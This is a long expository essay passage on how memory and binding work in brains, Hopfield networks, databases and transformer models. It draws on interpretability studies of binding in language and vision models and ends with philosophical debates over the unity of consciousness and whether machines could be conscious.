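Even some of the information people are holding in mind may be dormant. According to *Robust Short-Term Memory without Synaptic Learning*, lasting changes to synapses take at least minutes, which is too slow to explain memory over a few seconds. Neuroscientists long assumed that working memory depended on continuous firing instead. In 2008, Gianluigi Mongillo, Omri Barak and Misha Tsodyks proposed another mechanism. After a neuron fires, leftover calcium strengthens its outgoing synapses for about a second. The neurons for a remembered item could then fall silent and still respond more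 readily than others to the next signal. Neuroscientists call this activity-silent working memory.

In 2016, Nathan Rose and colleagues found evidence that the brain can hold an item in memory without continuous firing. They asked people to remember two items and told them which would be tested first. Brain activity specific to the other item disappeared from the recordings. A magnetic pulse briefly brought it back, but only while people might still need the item later in the trial. Weak firing that the recordings failed to detect could also explain this result. If the brain does store items without firing, it can briefly hold the colour of a cup in much the same way as a memory chip, in a physical state that has no effect until a signal arrives.

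Memory cells do not affect one another, and engineers take care to keep them independent because a cell that changed its neighbour would corrupt the data. A defender could also point to this independence, but the cells can still have linked contents, as the cards in a cross-referenced index do. Whether the independence matters for consciousness is a question about causal integration.

The remaining defence is that users supply the database's meaning. If someone replaced "Anna" with "Ben" throughout the database, the queries would run just as well. The brain has no user to interpret its signals. Evans and Collins observe that "neural firing is just an electrical signal" and argue that the meaning of any node must ultimately come from neurons that interact with the outside world.

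By that standard, a table that somebody typed in depends heavily on its users. Photo software depends on them less, because light from Anna's face produced the images it groups, and it groups them before anyone names her. A robot that found her with its own camera would depend on them even less. The defence therefore identifies something many databases lack, but it concerns how a system's representations connect to the world, not whether they connect to one another.

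### Recall from a fragment

In pattern completion, part of a memory brings back the rest without using an address. A memory that can be retrieved from part of its content is called content-addressable. The physicist John Hopfield described a simple network with this kind of memory in 1982.

Suppose a network has six units, each either on (1) or off (−1), and has to store a day with Anna and the dog at the beach and a day with Ben and the cat in the forest.

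| Memory | Anna | Beach | Dog | Ben | Forest | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach day | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Forest day | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every pair of units has a connection with a strength, or weight. For each memory, the network adds 1 to the weight if the two units are in the same state and subtracts 1 if they are in different states. After the network has stored both memories, the weight between "Anna" and "beach" is 2, and the weight between "Anna" and "forest" is −2.

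To recall a memory, the network starts with part of it. Suppose "Anna" is on and the other units are at 0, neither on nor off. Each unit multiplies the state of every other unit by the weight between them and adds up the results. It turns on if the total is positive and off if it is negative. "Beach" and "dog" each receive 2 and turn on, while "Ben", "forest" and "cat" each receive −2 and turn off. The network has now recovered the whole memory of the day at the beach from "Anna" alone.

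Hopfield gave each state of the network an energy, calculated by multiplying the states of each pair of units together and by their weight, adding up the results for all pairs, and reversing the sign. With only "Anna" decided, the energy is 0. With the whole beach day restored, each of the 15 pairs adds 2 to the sum, so the energy is −30. *From Focused Thought to Reveries* explains that each change lowers the network's energy, until it reaches a low point where no single change would lower it further. Stored memories are such low points, so the network moves towards them like a ball rolling into a dip.

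All the memories share the same weights, so a new one can damage the others or be lost itself. The beach day and the forest day don't interfere with each other, because they are exact opposites and so produce identical weights. But if the network also stores a second forest day, with Anna and the cat, it can't hold that memory. Even when it starts with that exact scene, the "Anna" unit receives a total of −1 and turns off, and the "Ben" unit turns on, which changes the memory into the day when Ben was there. Hopfield estimated that a network could recall about 0.15 memories per unit before errors became severe, or 150 memories for 1,000 units.

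This differs from a database, where adding a row to a table doesn't change the other rows. But a Hopfield network doesn't have more structure than a database. Its weights don't record what kind of relation connects two items, so the beach day would be the same pattern whether Anna chased the dog or the dog chased Anna. This kind of recall also doesn't require a brain. Researchers run Hopfield networks on ordinary computers, and Apple's software identifies a new face by comparing it with stored examples, without needing a memory address.

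### Do brains need addressable memory?

Some cognitive scientists think that the brain must also have something like a computer's numbered locations. Gallistel and King (2009) argued in *Memory and the Computational Brain* that neuroscience should recognize an addressable memory that the brain can write to and read from. A desert ant that has wandered about looking for food can run straight back to its nest. If it has gone 30 metres east and 40 metres north, it has to run 50 metres roughly southwest. To work this out, it has to keep a running total of its movements. Gallistel and King argued that the ant needs to store values it can use in a calculation, and that stronger or weaker associations cannot provide them.

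*The Demise of the Synapse As the Locus of Memory* connects this argument with the theory of computation. A finite-state machine's only memory is its current state. Adding a tape on which it can write symbols and read them back makes it a Turing machine, which can carry out far more computations. Gallistel and King think the brain needs the equivalent of the tape.

*The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (Gershman, 2022) reviews experiments that support them. In one, animals learned that something would happen five seconds after a signal ended. The experimenters then followed that signal with a new one. The animals responded more strongly to the new signal, although it had never occurred together with the event. This makes sense if they had stored the interval and worked out that the new signal came closer to the event, but it is puzzling if they had only associated the two signals.

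Gershman doubts that synapses store such facts. Many experiments show that changing animals' synapses changes their behavior, but synapses might be needed to express a memory stored somewhere else. He suggests that molecules inside neurons store facts about how the world works, while synapses store what the brain needs to infer causes from sensations. Nobody has identified the molecular code, so his proposal remains speculative.

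Critics of Gallistel and King think the two underestimate ordinary neural mechanisms. The review *Challenging neuroscience to explain cognition* (2010) argues that they attack a straw man, because most cognitive neuroscientists already believe the brain has representations. *Dead Reckoning in the Desert Ant* defends network models of the ant's navigation, but accepts that something like Gallistel's main claim must be right for more sophisticated thought. *Remembering the “when”* counts at least 288 ways that changes in synapses could store what happened, where and when. These mechanisms are hypothetical, but they make it harder to argue that synapses couldn't store this information.

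Gallistel and King's view implies that the brain contains something much closer to computer memory than Koch or Edelman supposed, while their critics think synapses store the same facts. On either view, most of what a person remembers is inactive at any moment.

### Comparing like with like

A hard disk should therefore be compared with dormant synapses, and brain activity with a running program. While the query about Anna runs, the linked content is active and guides what the computer does. The processor follows the links between the tables, and these links determine which pictures appear on the screen and in what order. Changing a single row in Appearances would put a different picture on the screen.

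The running query still differs from the activity of a brain recognizing a face. An ordinary processor core works on only a few values at a time and writes the results back to memory, whereas millions of neurons affect one another at once. Adding rows to the tables would not remove this difference, because it lies in how the machine's parts interact, not in what its records represent.

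## Do artificial neural networks bind what they process?

A language model learns from text by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units, without the human-designed tables that a database would use to record who loves what. It therefore belongs to the family of networks that, according to Fodor and Pylyshyn, treat their contents as a list. Researchers can now test that claim by reading and altering a network's internal states while it runs.

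### How attention joins words

A list of the words in "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" isn't enough to answer "Who loves pie?", since "Pete loves pie, Ann loves jam" contains the same words.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector and revises these vectors in a series of layers. Each layer includes an operation called attention, which moves information from some positions in the text to others. This differs from the selective attention that psychologists study, because it runs at every position at once and need not favour any one object.

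In each layer, the network calculates a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. The query describes what information to look for, the key describes what a position contains, and the value is the information it passes on. The network scores a query against each key by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. It then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives weights that add up to 1. The query's position receives the weighted average of all the values.

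Suppose the query from the second "pie" scores 4 against the key of the first "pie" and 0 against the key of "jam". Ignoring the other words, the first "pie" gets a weight of e⁴/(e⁴ + 1) = 0.98 and "jam" gets 1/(e⁴ + 1) = 0.02, so almost all the information comes from the first "pie". In an earlier layer, that position could have taken in information from "Ann", which comes before it in the same clause. The second "pie" can therefore get information about Ann through the first. If Pete had loved pie instead, the same steps would have led to Pete.

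The network calculates these weights afresh for each text, so it doesn't need a dedicated unit for every combination. It can join Ann to a purple teapot even if the pair never occurred in its training data. But only experiments can show whether trained models use attention this way.

### Tags for words that belong together

In 2023, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt proposed that language models use "binding IDs", which *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes as internal tags shared by words that belong together. "Pete" and "jam" would share one tag, and "Ann" and "pie" another. The tag is a vector added to the word's own vector, so the model can represent both what a word means and what it goes with at the same position.

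*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a way to test for such tags. The experimenters average the model's internal vector over many questions about the first pair in a text, and do the same for the second pair. Then, while the model is processing a question about the first pair, they subtract the first average and add the second. A model that relies on tags should now give the answer for the wrong pair. Editing Feng and Steinhardt's tags can indeed swap or redirect relations in this way, according to Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*

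Later work suggested that the tags record order, so that the model finds Ann by going to the second clause. Most of the evidence came from texts with only two or three pairs.

### Position, word and pointer

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested longer lists and found that models combine three ways of retrieving an answer. Positional retrieval uses the clause's place in the list. Lexical retrieval finds the clause that contains the word in the question, "Ann". Reflexive retrieval follows a pointer directly to the answer word.

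All three normally give the same answer, so the experimenters had to make them disagree. They ran a model on two texts:

- Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

They then copied the internal state at the last word of the second text into the same place in the first, and let the model finish its answer. The right answer to the first text is "tea", but the copied state came from a question about Ann, whose clause was second, and the answer to that question was "pie". Each kind of retrieval should therefore give a different answer.

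| What the model uses from the copied state | Answer it should now give |
|---|---|
| Position: the second clause | jam |
| Word: the clause with "Ann" | ale |
| Pointer: the word "pie" | pie |
| Nothing | tea |

In a list of 20 clauses, the copied position controlled a small Gemma 2 model's answers near the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 percent of answers. Many of the remaining answers came from clauses close to the right one, as if the model encoded the position only roughly. People similarly confuse neighbouring items in working memory.

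The other two kinds of retrieval compensate for this weakness, and word order determines which one the model uses. A language model's attention only runs from later words to earlier ones. In "Ann loves pie", the model can store information about Ann at the position of "pie", so lexical retrieval can answer "What does Ann love?" But it can't store anything about the pie at the position of "Ann", because "pie" hasn't appeared yet. To answer "Who loves pie?", the model has to find a pointer to "Ann" and follow it.

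Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether this pointer was actually the answer, already worked out. They changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", a word that did not appear in the first, and copied the state across. The model did not answer "cod", though it did when they copied the state from one layer later. The earlier state must therefore have contained a pointer, which was useless in a text without the word it pointed to.

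The experimenters also built a simple mathematical model of the mixture, which scores each clause by adding a bell curve centred on the copied position, a bonus for the clause that the word picks out, and a bonus for the clause that the pointer picks out. The bell curve is narrow at the ends of the list and wide in the middle. The resulting probabilities scored 0.95 for similarity to the language model's own, where 1 means identical. Position alone scored 0.44, worse than giving every clause the same probability. The "95% agreement" measures how well the mathematical model predicts the language model's answers, right or wrong, and the main result comes from one small language model on one task.

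The overall pattern is more general, appearing in nine models from three families, with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths). All nine did two of the ten tasks, and two did all ten. When the experimenters put up to 10,000 tokens of filler between the clauses, lexical retrieval weakened and the positions of the early clauses became very blurred. This might help explain why language models often miss facts in the middle of long documents.

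These experiments answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's charge fairly directly. Fodor and Pylyshyn described networks whose nodes were merely active together, whereas in a transformer a particular internal state determines which person goes with which food, and replacing that state predictably changes the answer.

Following a story takes more than binding entities to attributes in pairs, since Ann may love pie, live in Leeds and work for Pete. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports a grid-like arrangement, similar to Smolensky's tensor products, in which each cell stands for one entity and one relation. A decoder can read the matching attribute from the cell.

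However, a model doesn't seem to keep every link ready for use. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), a model read a text that gave each of two things one colour in reality and another in a painting. At the word for one thing, that thing's colours were only slightly easier to decode than the other's, and this advantage disappeared after about 16 sentences of filler. The model apparently goes back to the original words when a question requires it. Until then, the link is closer to a stored representation than an active one.

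### Colours and shapes in an image

A vision transformer divides a picture into small patches and represents each with its own vector, called a spatial token. Many vision transformers also have a summary token for the whole picture. Huang and colleagues compared the two kinds of token in the model DINOv2-Large, using their measure of binding information, the reduction in uncertainty about which objects are present.

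They generated pictures from eight colours and eight shapes, which allow 64 different objects. Each picture contained 18 objects that together used six of the colours and six of the shapes. Identifying the objects in a test picture required 39.9 bits of information. They then trained separate networks, called probes, to identify the objects from DINOv2's tokens. The best probe of the summary token recovered 19.4 bits, or 48.5 percent. A probe given all the spatial tokens recovered 36.8 bits, or 92.2 percent.

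The summary token recorded features much better than objects. Probes of it made about 91 percent fewer errors than simple guessing when identifying which colours and shapes were present, but only 64 percent fewer when identifying which objects were present. By this measure, the network has something close to a scene in its spatial tokens but loses much of it when it condenses the picture into one vector.

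A probe that could only take a weighted sum of the summary token's numbers recovered 0.8 percent of the binding information that remained once the features were known. A probe that could also multiply pairs of those numbers recovered 37.9 percent. Anything that reads the token only through weighted sums would therefore get little more than a list of features, even though the token contains many of the pairings.

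Even the 92.2 percent figure measures only what a trained probe can extract. A probe learns from thousands of labelled examples and can detect patterns that no part of the network responds to.

### Information that a model has but doesn't use

Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, gave Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open language model, lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." A probe could decode Alice's trait both at the words about Alice and at the words about Bob, where the model stored it in a different form.

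They then replaced the internal states at either Alice's words or Bob's and checked whether the model's answers changed. To answer "Is anyone tall?", the model used only the copy at Alice's words. Changing the copy at Bob's words had virtually no effect. The same was true when the model had to name the tall person. But the model did use information about Alice at Bob's words to work out who came after her in the list, and similar information helped it detect whether two neighbours had opposite traits.

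This limit may explain why many models have trouble with sentences in which one word belongs to two pairings, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." To say what Bob prepares, a model has to link "food" to two people in two different ways, and do the same for "drinks". Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance, and several much larger models often got it wrong. Most models were nearly perfect when four separate sentences gave the same facts, so the words and the question were not the source of the difficulty.

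Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the newer models in the test, usually succeeded. Bogdan and Lindsey could not examine the models' internal states, so they don't know how the models did it. The test required an immediate answer, but a model that can reason in writing first could split the sentence into four, much as people in the colour-and-letter task helped themselves by repeating the pairings.

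### Which patches belong to the same object?

Li and colleagues tested whether vision transformers represent two patches of a picture as parts of one object by training a probe on pairs of patches from photographs. With DINOv2-Large, the probe was right 90.2 percent of the time, compared with 72.6 percent for always answering "different". In one test picture with two identical red cars, the middle layers distinguished the cars, while later layers increasingly grouped patches by the kind of thing they showed.

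How a network learns seems to affect how strong the signal is. The probe reached 82.9 percent with CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, but only 76.3 percent with MAE, which learns to fill in missing patches. All these networks are transformers, so the architecture alone doesn't guarantee a strong signal.

Some evidence also suggests that DINOv2 uses the signal. When the researchers shuffled it among the patches, the network's score for separating individual objects fell from 35.1 to 28.2 percent, and the network did worse at its original training task. Li and colleagues don't claim to have shown that binding improves performance. They assumed that the probe cleanly separates the signal from everything else in the vectors, and if it doesn't, the shuffling may have damaged other information too.

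Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found weaknesses that the probe's average accuracy does not show. The probe recognized that two patches belonged together 97.5 percent of the time on the smallest objects but only 61.6 percent on the largest. This was mainly because patches far apart on the same object were harder to link, whatever the object's size. The probe was also 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects of the same kind, such as two chairs, than two of different kinds.

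Some of this is unsurprising, since neighbouring patches tend to look alike. But on Roelfsema's account, the visual cortex links distant parts of an object by spreading enhanced activity through it until the activity reaches the far end. A vision transformer has a fixed number of layers and no such process that can continue for as long as the object requires.

### When objects share features

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, sometimes make errors much like the illusory conjunctions of human vision. Huang and colleagues describe an experiment by Declan Campbell and colleagues in which a model listed the objects in a scene steadily less accurately as more of them shared features. In another experiment, a model shown a grid of drawings reported a triangle with an X inside it, although the two shapes were in neighbouring squares. Such errors became much rarer when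 the experimenters presented each square as a separate image.

Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, looked for the cause in Qwen2.5-VL, a small open model. They found that its internal states for a red T and a red L were more alike than those for a red T and a green L, as expected if the model reuses one representation of "red" for everything red. When it searched for a green T, its attention went mainly to objects that were green or T-shaped. Reusing representations lets a network recognize new combinations of features, but makes different objects easier to confuse, as in Rosenblatt's perceptron.

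To remedy this, they tried having the model deal with objects one at a time. They trained one version to answer questions about a picture directly and another to write down each object's coordinates, shape and colour before answering. Both versions became nearly perfect at the search task when trained on pictures of 50 objects with at most one target. But when the test pictures contained several targets, which should have made the task easier, only the version that listed the objects first still did well. The other had apparently learned a shortcut that worked only for pictures like those in its training.

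Counting gave a similar result. After training on pictures with up to ten objects, the pointing version could count up to 15, while the direct version's accuracy fell to zero on the larger numbers.

Pointing also reduced the model's internal attention to the distractors. In Molmo, another model that points, internal attention moved from object to object as the model wrote their coordinates. Replacing the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for another made Molmo more likely to write the second object's coordinates. So the written list wasn't just a report of a result reached in some other way.

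Haputhanthri and colleagues conclude that pointing eliminates binding errors, just as Treisman's theory says attending to one object at a time does for people. The evidence is good for computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes. In photographs of real scenes, pointing helped with larger numbers of objects, but the models with and without pointing both did poorly even on the numbers they had trained on.

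### Do newer models still make these errors?

Many of the reported failures come from small or old models. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Attention?*, gave the same search displays to 1,250 people and three lightweight models from 2025. The displays that produced the most errors in people also tended to produce the most in the models, with a correlation of 0.82. When the target differed only in its combination of features, the models were wrong 40 to 50 percent of the time on some of the largest displays, close to guessing.

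More capable models do far better. In *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, Wick (2026) asked several models whether there was a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 letters, GPT-4o and o4-mini were right about half the time, which is chance level, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were right 98 percent of the time. GPT-5.5 wrote about five extra tokens of reasoning for each added letter when the target was present, much as people take longer to search when there are more letters. Opus 4.8 was just as accurate but usually wrote only about five tokens in total, so a written search isn't always necessary.

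Crowded photographs are harder. In *What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?*, Mundra, Mondal and colleagues (2026) asked people and models about the attributes of one thing among dozens of the same kind. On real photographs, people answered 89.3 percent of the questions correctly and the best model, GPT-5, answered 52.8 percent correctly. Always choosing the most common answer would score 34.3 percent.

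Not all of that gap is due to binding. The questions identified their targets with long descriptions, such as a woman's position relative to a person who was in turn identified by position relative to someone else. Marking the target on the picture raised accuracy by about 15 points on average. Still, the models misidentified a pillow's type only 26 percent of the time, but its colour 78 percent of the time. If the pillows in a room are of one type but several colours, a model that selected the wrong pillow would produce this pattern of errors.

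Several more capable models have come out since GPT-5, and the study did not include the latest ones. Scores on the simpler search task rose quickly from chance to 98 percent, so the study's results are a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

### Linked content and consciousness

Errors like these don't show that a system has no linked content, since people also put the right colour on the wrong letter. The experiments that altered internal states provide stronger evidence. Those states carry information about which things belong together, and changing them changes the model's output. Neural networks therefore have linked content while running, even though they use the same kind of hardware as Koch's laptop.

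Whether they are conscious is a separate question. If linked content is sufficient for consciousness, then a model with two billion parameters has an experience when it infers what Ann loves. Anyone who finds this implausible needs a further condition, perhaps about how the physical parts of the system affect one another. None of these experiments tested for such a condition.

Bogdan and Lindsey tentatively compare the unused copy of Alice's height to blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond to things they say they cannot see. The comparison works for access, because in both cases information affects some responses and is unavailable for others. But blindsight is striking because the same people report seeing things elsewhere in the visual field, and we have good reason to believe them. Nobody has yet established that a language model has any experience from which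 the unused information could be missing.

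## Does linking contents explain why experience is unified?

A person who sees a red square while a bell rings has one experience that includes both the sight and the sound. William James (1890), in *The Principles of Psychology*, gave an example that shows why it is hard to get this unity by adding parts together. Each of twelve men is told one word of a twelve-word sentence and thinks of it as intently as he can. Whether the men stand in a row or crowd together, none of them will be conscious of the whole sentence.

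We can set out the argument in steps:

1. Each man is conscious only of his own word.
2. Moving the men closer together, or having them think harder, doesn't change what each is conscious of.
3. To be conscious of the sentence, someone must be conscious of all twelve words together.
4. Twelve experiences of single words therefore don't add up to an experience of the sentence.

If an experience of the sentence did arise, it would be a thirteenth experience. James made this point with a hundred feelings, calling consciousness of the whole group a "hundred-and-first feeling". He allowed that some law of nature might produce this new feeling whenever the hundred came together, but he held that nobody could deduce it from the original hundred and that they wouldn't be parts of it.

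James thought things combine only by acting on something else. Muscle fibres pull together because they share a tendon. If they were cut loose, each could contract just as hard, but there would be no joint pull. Some philosophers thought the soul did for feelings what the tendon does for muscles. James left that open, but argued that signals combine in the brain before there is any feeling, and that one overall brain process is then accompanied by one experience. He pointed out that cutting the paths between a person's hearing centre and the rest of the cortex separates the words they hear from their other ideas. If small feelings could fuse by themselves, a cut through nerve tissue shouldn't stop them.

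So the argument is aimed at theories that build experiences out of smaller experiences. It leaves open whether many neurons, none of them conscious, could produce a single experience.

### What if the men could talk?

Suppose the men say their words aloud in order. Each man then hears the sentence, so there are twelve separate experiences of it. If they whisper their words to one man instead, only he is conscious of the sentence. In both cases the words are unified inside somebody's head, and the example doesn't explain how. The men could also write their words in order on a slip of paper, which would then have linked content even if nobody read it.

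Sevush (2005), in *Single-Neuron Theory of Consciousness*, proposed that the brain is like the men who all hear the sentence. On his theory, each neuron is separately conscious, and many neurons at the front of the brain have similar, complex patterns of electrical activity at the same time. A person would then be a "chorus of minds" that behaves like a single mind. This avoids having to combine experiences across neurons, but a single neuron also has many parts, so we can still ask why its experience is unified.

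The case is harder if the men exchange signals under rules that let the group answer questions about the sentence, even though none of them ever learns it. The philosopher Ned Block imagined something similar on a larger scale, with the population of China exchanging signals as neurons do. People disagree about whether such a group would have an experience of its own. James's example can't settle the disagreement because his men don't interact.

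### Unity without a common object

In *What is the Unity of Consciousness?* (2003), Bayne and Chalmers define phenomenal unity by inclusion. Two experiences are unified if there is something it is like to have both at once, and this larger experience includes what it is like to have each. Seeing the square and hearing the bell are both parts of the experience of seeing the square while hearing the bell.

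Experiencing a red square and the sound of a bell together is different from feature binding. A person sees the red and the square shape as belonging to one object, but doesn't take the bell's sound to belong to the square. Contents experienced together don't even have to share a space. Someone can feel melancholy while looking at the square, although the melancholy isn't to the left or right of it.

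Hirstein (2012), in *Mindmelding*, treats unity as the top level of binding. The brain binds signals into features, features into objects, sights to sounds, and objects into surroundings, then adds emotions and memories to make a full conscious state. He notes that a single brain area where everything came together would still need binding, because its parts would be in different places.

It is hard to say what the final step of binding would add. If the brain forms a further representation with the content "red square and bell, now", this would be a third representation in addition to those of the square and the bell because, as James pointed out, an idea of *a* plus an idea of *b* is not an idea of *a* and *b* together. We could then ask what makes the third part of the same experience as the other two, and adding a fourth would only raise the question again. Bayne and Chalmers avoid this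 regress because their larger experience contains the smaller ones instead of existing alongside them. This defines unity but doesn't explain how a brain comes to have such an experience.

Linked content is closer to what Bayne and Chalmers call access unity, which two states have if the person can report and use their contents together. They argue that access unity can fail, citing an experiment George Sperling published in 1960. He flashed three rows of four letters for a quarter of a second, then played a tone to indicate which row people should report. People averaged 3.3 correct letters whichever row it was, which suggests that about ten of the twelve letters were still available when the tone sounded. But when they had to report the whole display, they averaged only 4.5.

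On this reading, people had access to each row but not to all three together. Bayne and Chalmers acknowledge that people might instead have had access to everything until reporting interfered. Either way, they see no reason to think that the experience itself was not unified. Whether the letters looked sharp or hazy, there was presumably something it was like to see the whole display.

Bayne and Chalmers suggest that phenomenal unity, unlike access unity, can never fail. According to their unity thesis, all the experiences a subject has at one time are necessarily parts of a single experience. Their main reason is that the alternative seems inconceivable, though they say they are not certain of the thesis. They also argue that the thesis isn't trivial, because the same isn't true of beliefs. Someone can hold two beliefs without ever combining them into one larger belief.

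*On Bayne and Chalmers' Phenomenal Unity Thesis* (2020) replies that the thesis doesn't specify what a subject is, and that every plausible definition makes it trivially true. For example, if a subject is defined as whatever has one unified set of experiences, two separate sets would mean two subjects. If the thesis is trivially true, it can't rule out any theory of consciousness, and we would still need to explain why a brain has one unified set of experiences and not hundreds.

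### Building blocks or a single field

In *The Quilt of Consciousness*, Bayne contrasts theories he calls atomistic and holistic. John Searle had drawn a similar contrast between "building block" and "unified field" theories. A building-block theory starts with parts that are conscious independently. Semir Zeki and Andreas Bartels, for instance, proposed that activity at each stage of the visual system produces its own "micro-consciousness" of colour, motion or some other feature. The brain would then need a way to join these into one experience.

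According to a holistic theory, the colour and the sound are conscious only as parts of the whole. Bayne compares this to a body, whose organs develop as parts of it and don't need to be bound together afterwards. James's argument doesn't count against such a theory, because the theory doesn't build the whole by adding up separate experiences.

Bayne favours holism. The senses influence one another so much that it is hard to treat vision or hearing as self-contained. For example, people may see a single flash as two if they hear two beeps with it. Consciousness also usually comes back all at once on waking, not one sense at a time. His main argument is that a mechanism for joining experiences should sometimes break down and leave loose fragments, and he knows of no disorder in which it does. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a fragment cut off from the rest of experience might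 also be cut off from speech and memory, leaving the patient unable to report it.

Building-block theorists point out that activity in different brain areas correlates with different contents of experience. Activity in area MT, for example, correlates with seeing motion. Bayne replies that a slice of MT in a bottle would probably produce no visual experience, however much current ran through it. On this view, MT helps determine what an experience is of, but having any experience at all requires wider activity. A building-block theorist could accept this and compare the wider activity to a power supply shared by many separate lamps.

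Holism also doesn't explain why particular experiences belong to one whole and others don't. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) report in *Don't forget the boundary problem!* that when a reviewer pressed Bayne on this question, he was unsure what an answer would require.

### Is joint availability enough?

Functionalists define mental states by what they do. Peebles (2021), in *Phenomenology and the unity of consciousness*, argues that we don't need phenomenal unity as well as access unity. In his view, the feeling of unity is just the perception of features on objects and of objects in a common space. He attributes all of unity's other effects to access unity, meaning that contents are available together. Someone who hears a doorbell while looking at a square can mention both, judge which came first, and decide to stop looking and answer the door. He thinks that once we have explained these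 perceptions and abilities, there is no further unity to explain.

On this account, the group in James's example has no unity because nothing in it can use all twelve words together. The account also explains why two people's experiences are separate, since the taste of one person's soup isn't directly available to guide what the other says.

However, Bayne and Chalmers argue that many functionalist theories conflict with their unity thesis. Suppose an experience is conscious whenever its content is available for report and control. The square and the bell could each be available without being available together. The theory then implies that the person has both experiences but no experience that includes both, which is impossible if the unity thesis is true.

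A functionalist can reject the thesis and say that human consciousness is usually unified because the brain usually makes its contents available together. The functionalist must then accept that someone could see the square and hear the bell at the same moment without there being anything it is like to do both. Global workspace theory, on which contents compete to be broadcast across the brain, may avoid this consequence. Its supporters typically say that only one state can be broadcast at a time, in which case everything conscious belongs to that state.

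Another objection is that explaining how information becomes jointly available doesn't explain why anyone experiences it. A functionalist account of unity can avoid this objection by assuming that experiences exist and explaining only what unites them. But then joint availability is no evidence that a machine is conscious. A database can return Anna's photograph and age together even though it may have no experiences to unify.

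### The brain's electromagnetic field

Field theorists look for unity in the brain's physics instead. When neurons fire, charged particles move and produce an electromagnetic field. McFadden (2020), in *Integrating information in the brain's EM field*, proposes that consciousness is information in the brain's overall field, and that this field also influences the brain's activity. He argues that computers and networks of neurons integrate information only in time, because their outputs depend on many inputs that were never all together in one physical thing. He thinks only a field integrates information in space.

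*Carving Nature at Its Joints* illustrates this with a computer that forecasts the weather. The last logic gate's output, "rain", depends on all the data that went into the forecast. But the earlier gates did their work at earlier times, so no physical thing contains all that information at once. A compass needle, by contrast, responds to the magnetism of the whole planet, which the magnetic field combines without calculation.

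It isn't clear that a field is whole in the way needed to explain the unity of experience. A person's weight also combines the pull of every part of the Earth, but nobody concludes that it is an experience. Contributions from different sources add up at each point in a field, and the total doesn't show which colour goes with which shape. The same is true of a neuron that only adds its responses to colour and shape. In a field, that information has to be in the pattern across many points. That leaves the question of what makes the activity at all those points one experience, much as James asked about men who each think of one word of a sentence.

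McFadden has predicted that AI on conventional computers will never be conscious (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025, *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*). Computer circuits also produce electromagnetic fields, but engineers design the circuits so that stray fields don't change the results. According to *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), the field view allows for conscious artificial systems, provided their local fields can connect while keeping distinct contents.

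### Where does one experience end?

Fields create another difficulty because they have no obvious edge. The brain's field weakens quickly with distance but never quite reaches zero. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy use the term "boundary problem" for the question of why an experience ends where it does, which the philosopher Gregg Rosenberg set out in detail in 1998. They ask why there is a sharp edge between what a person experiences and everything else, and why it surrounds roughly one person's whole perspective instead of something smaller, such as a group of cells, or larger, such as a choir. A theory should also explain why two people's experiences stay separate, and how a person's boundary lasts while the contents of their experience change.

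The boundary problem also applies to theories based on links. If a causal connection or an association in a database were enough to unify two things, the links would run from the cup to the table, from the table to the room, and onward until everything belonged to one experience. Limiting an experience to a strongly connected region with weaker connections around it would require an arbitrary threshold for how much weaker those connections must be, and the region would have weaker connections within it too.

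Existing field theories offer partial answers to the problem. McFadden has suggested that the fluid around the brain shields it from outside fields. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy think this implies that two adjacent brains would share one perspective if someone could safely remove the shielding. Other theorists count only strong, local fields, which fade before they reach another head. But one brain contains many such fields, and it is unclear which is the person's experience.

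Gómez-Emilsson and Percy propose that the field's topology supplies the boundary. Topological properties are those that survive stretching, bending and twisting. For example, the ends of a string are either joined or not, and pulling the string into a different shape doesn't change that. If a field's topology closed off a pocket in a similar way, the pocket would have a definite edge even though the field's strength changed gradually. Each pocket could then be one experience.

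This is a proposal about what fields could do in principle. It also relies on experience having a sharp edge, at least sometimes. Introspection leads Gómez-Emilsson and Percy to believe that it does, but they recognise that some people find the edges of their awareness fuzzy.

### Slicing a computer in two

A thought experiment from Nick Bostrom in 2006 raises a related problem for digital consciousness. Chris Percy and Andrés Gómez-Emilsson later named it the slicing problem and illustrated it with a computer that runs on water. As Campero and colleagues describe the electronic version, someone gradually inserts an insulator along all the wires of a computer, until it has become two computers running the same program. The argument against functionalism goes roughly as follows:

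1. Suppose that running a certain program is sufficient for an experience.
2. Before the slicing, one computer runs the program, so there is one experience.
3. After the slicing, two computers run it, so there are two.
4. But the insulator hasn't changed any step of the program, and the same currents flow through each half of the wires as before.
5. So either the insulator created an experience without changing the computation, or both experiences were there from the start.

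If both experiences were there from the start, it is hard to justify stopping at two, since we could imagine slicing the wires more thinly. If the insulator created the second experience, it is hard to say when, because the insulator went in gradually. Bostrom concluded from similar cases that there could be a fractional number of experiences.

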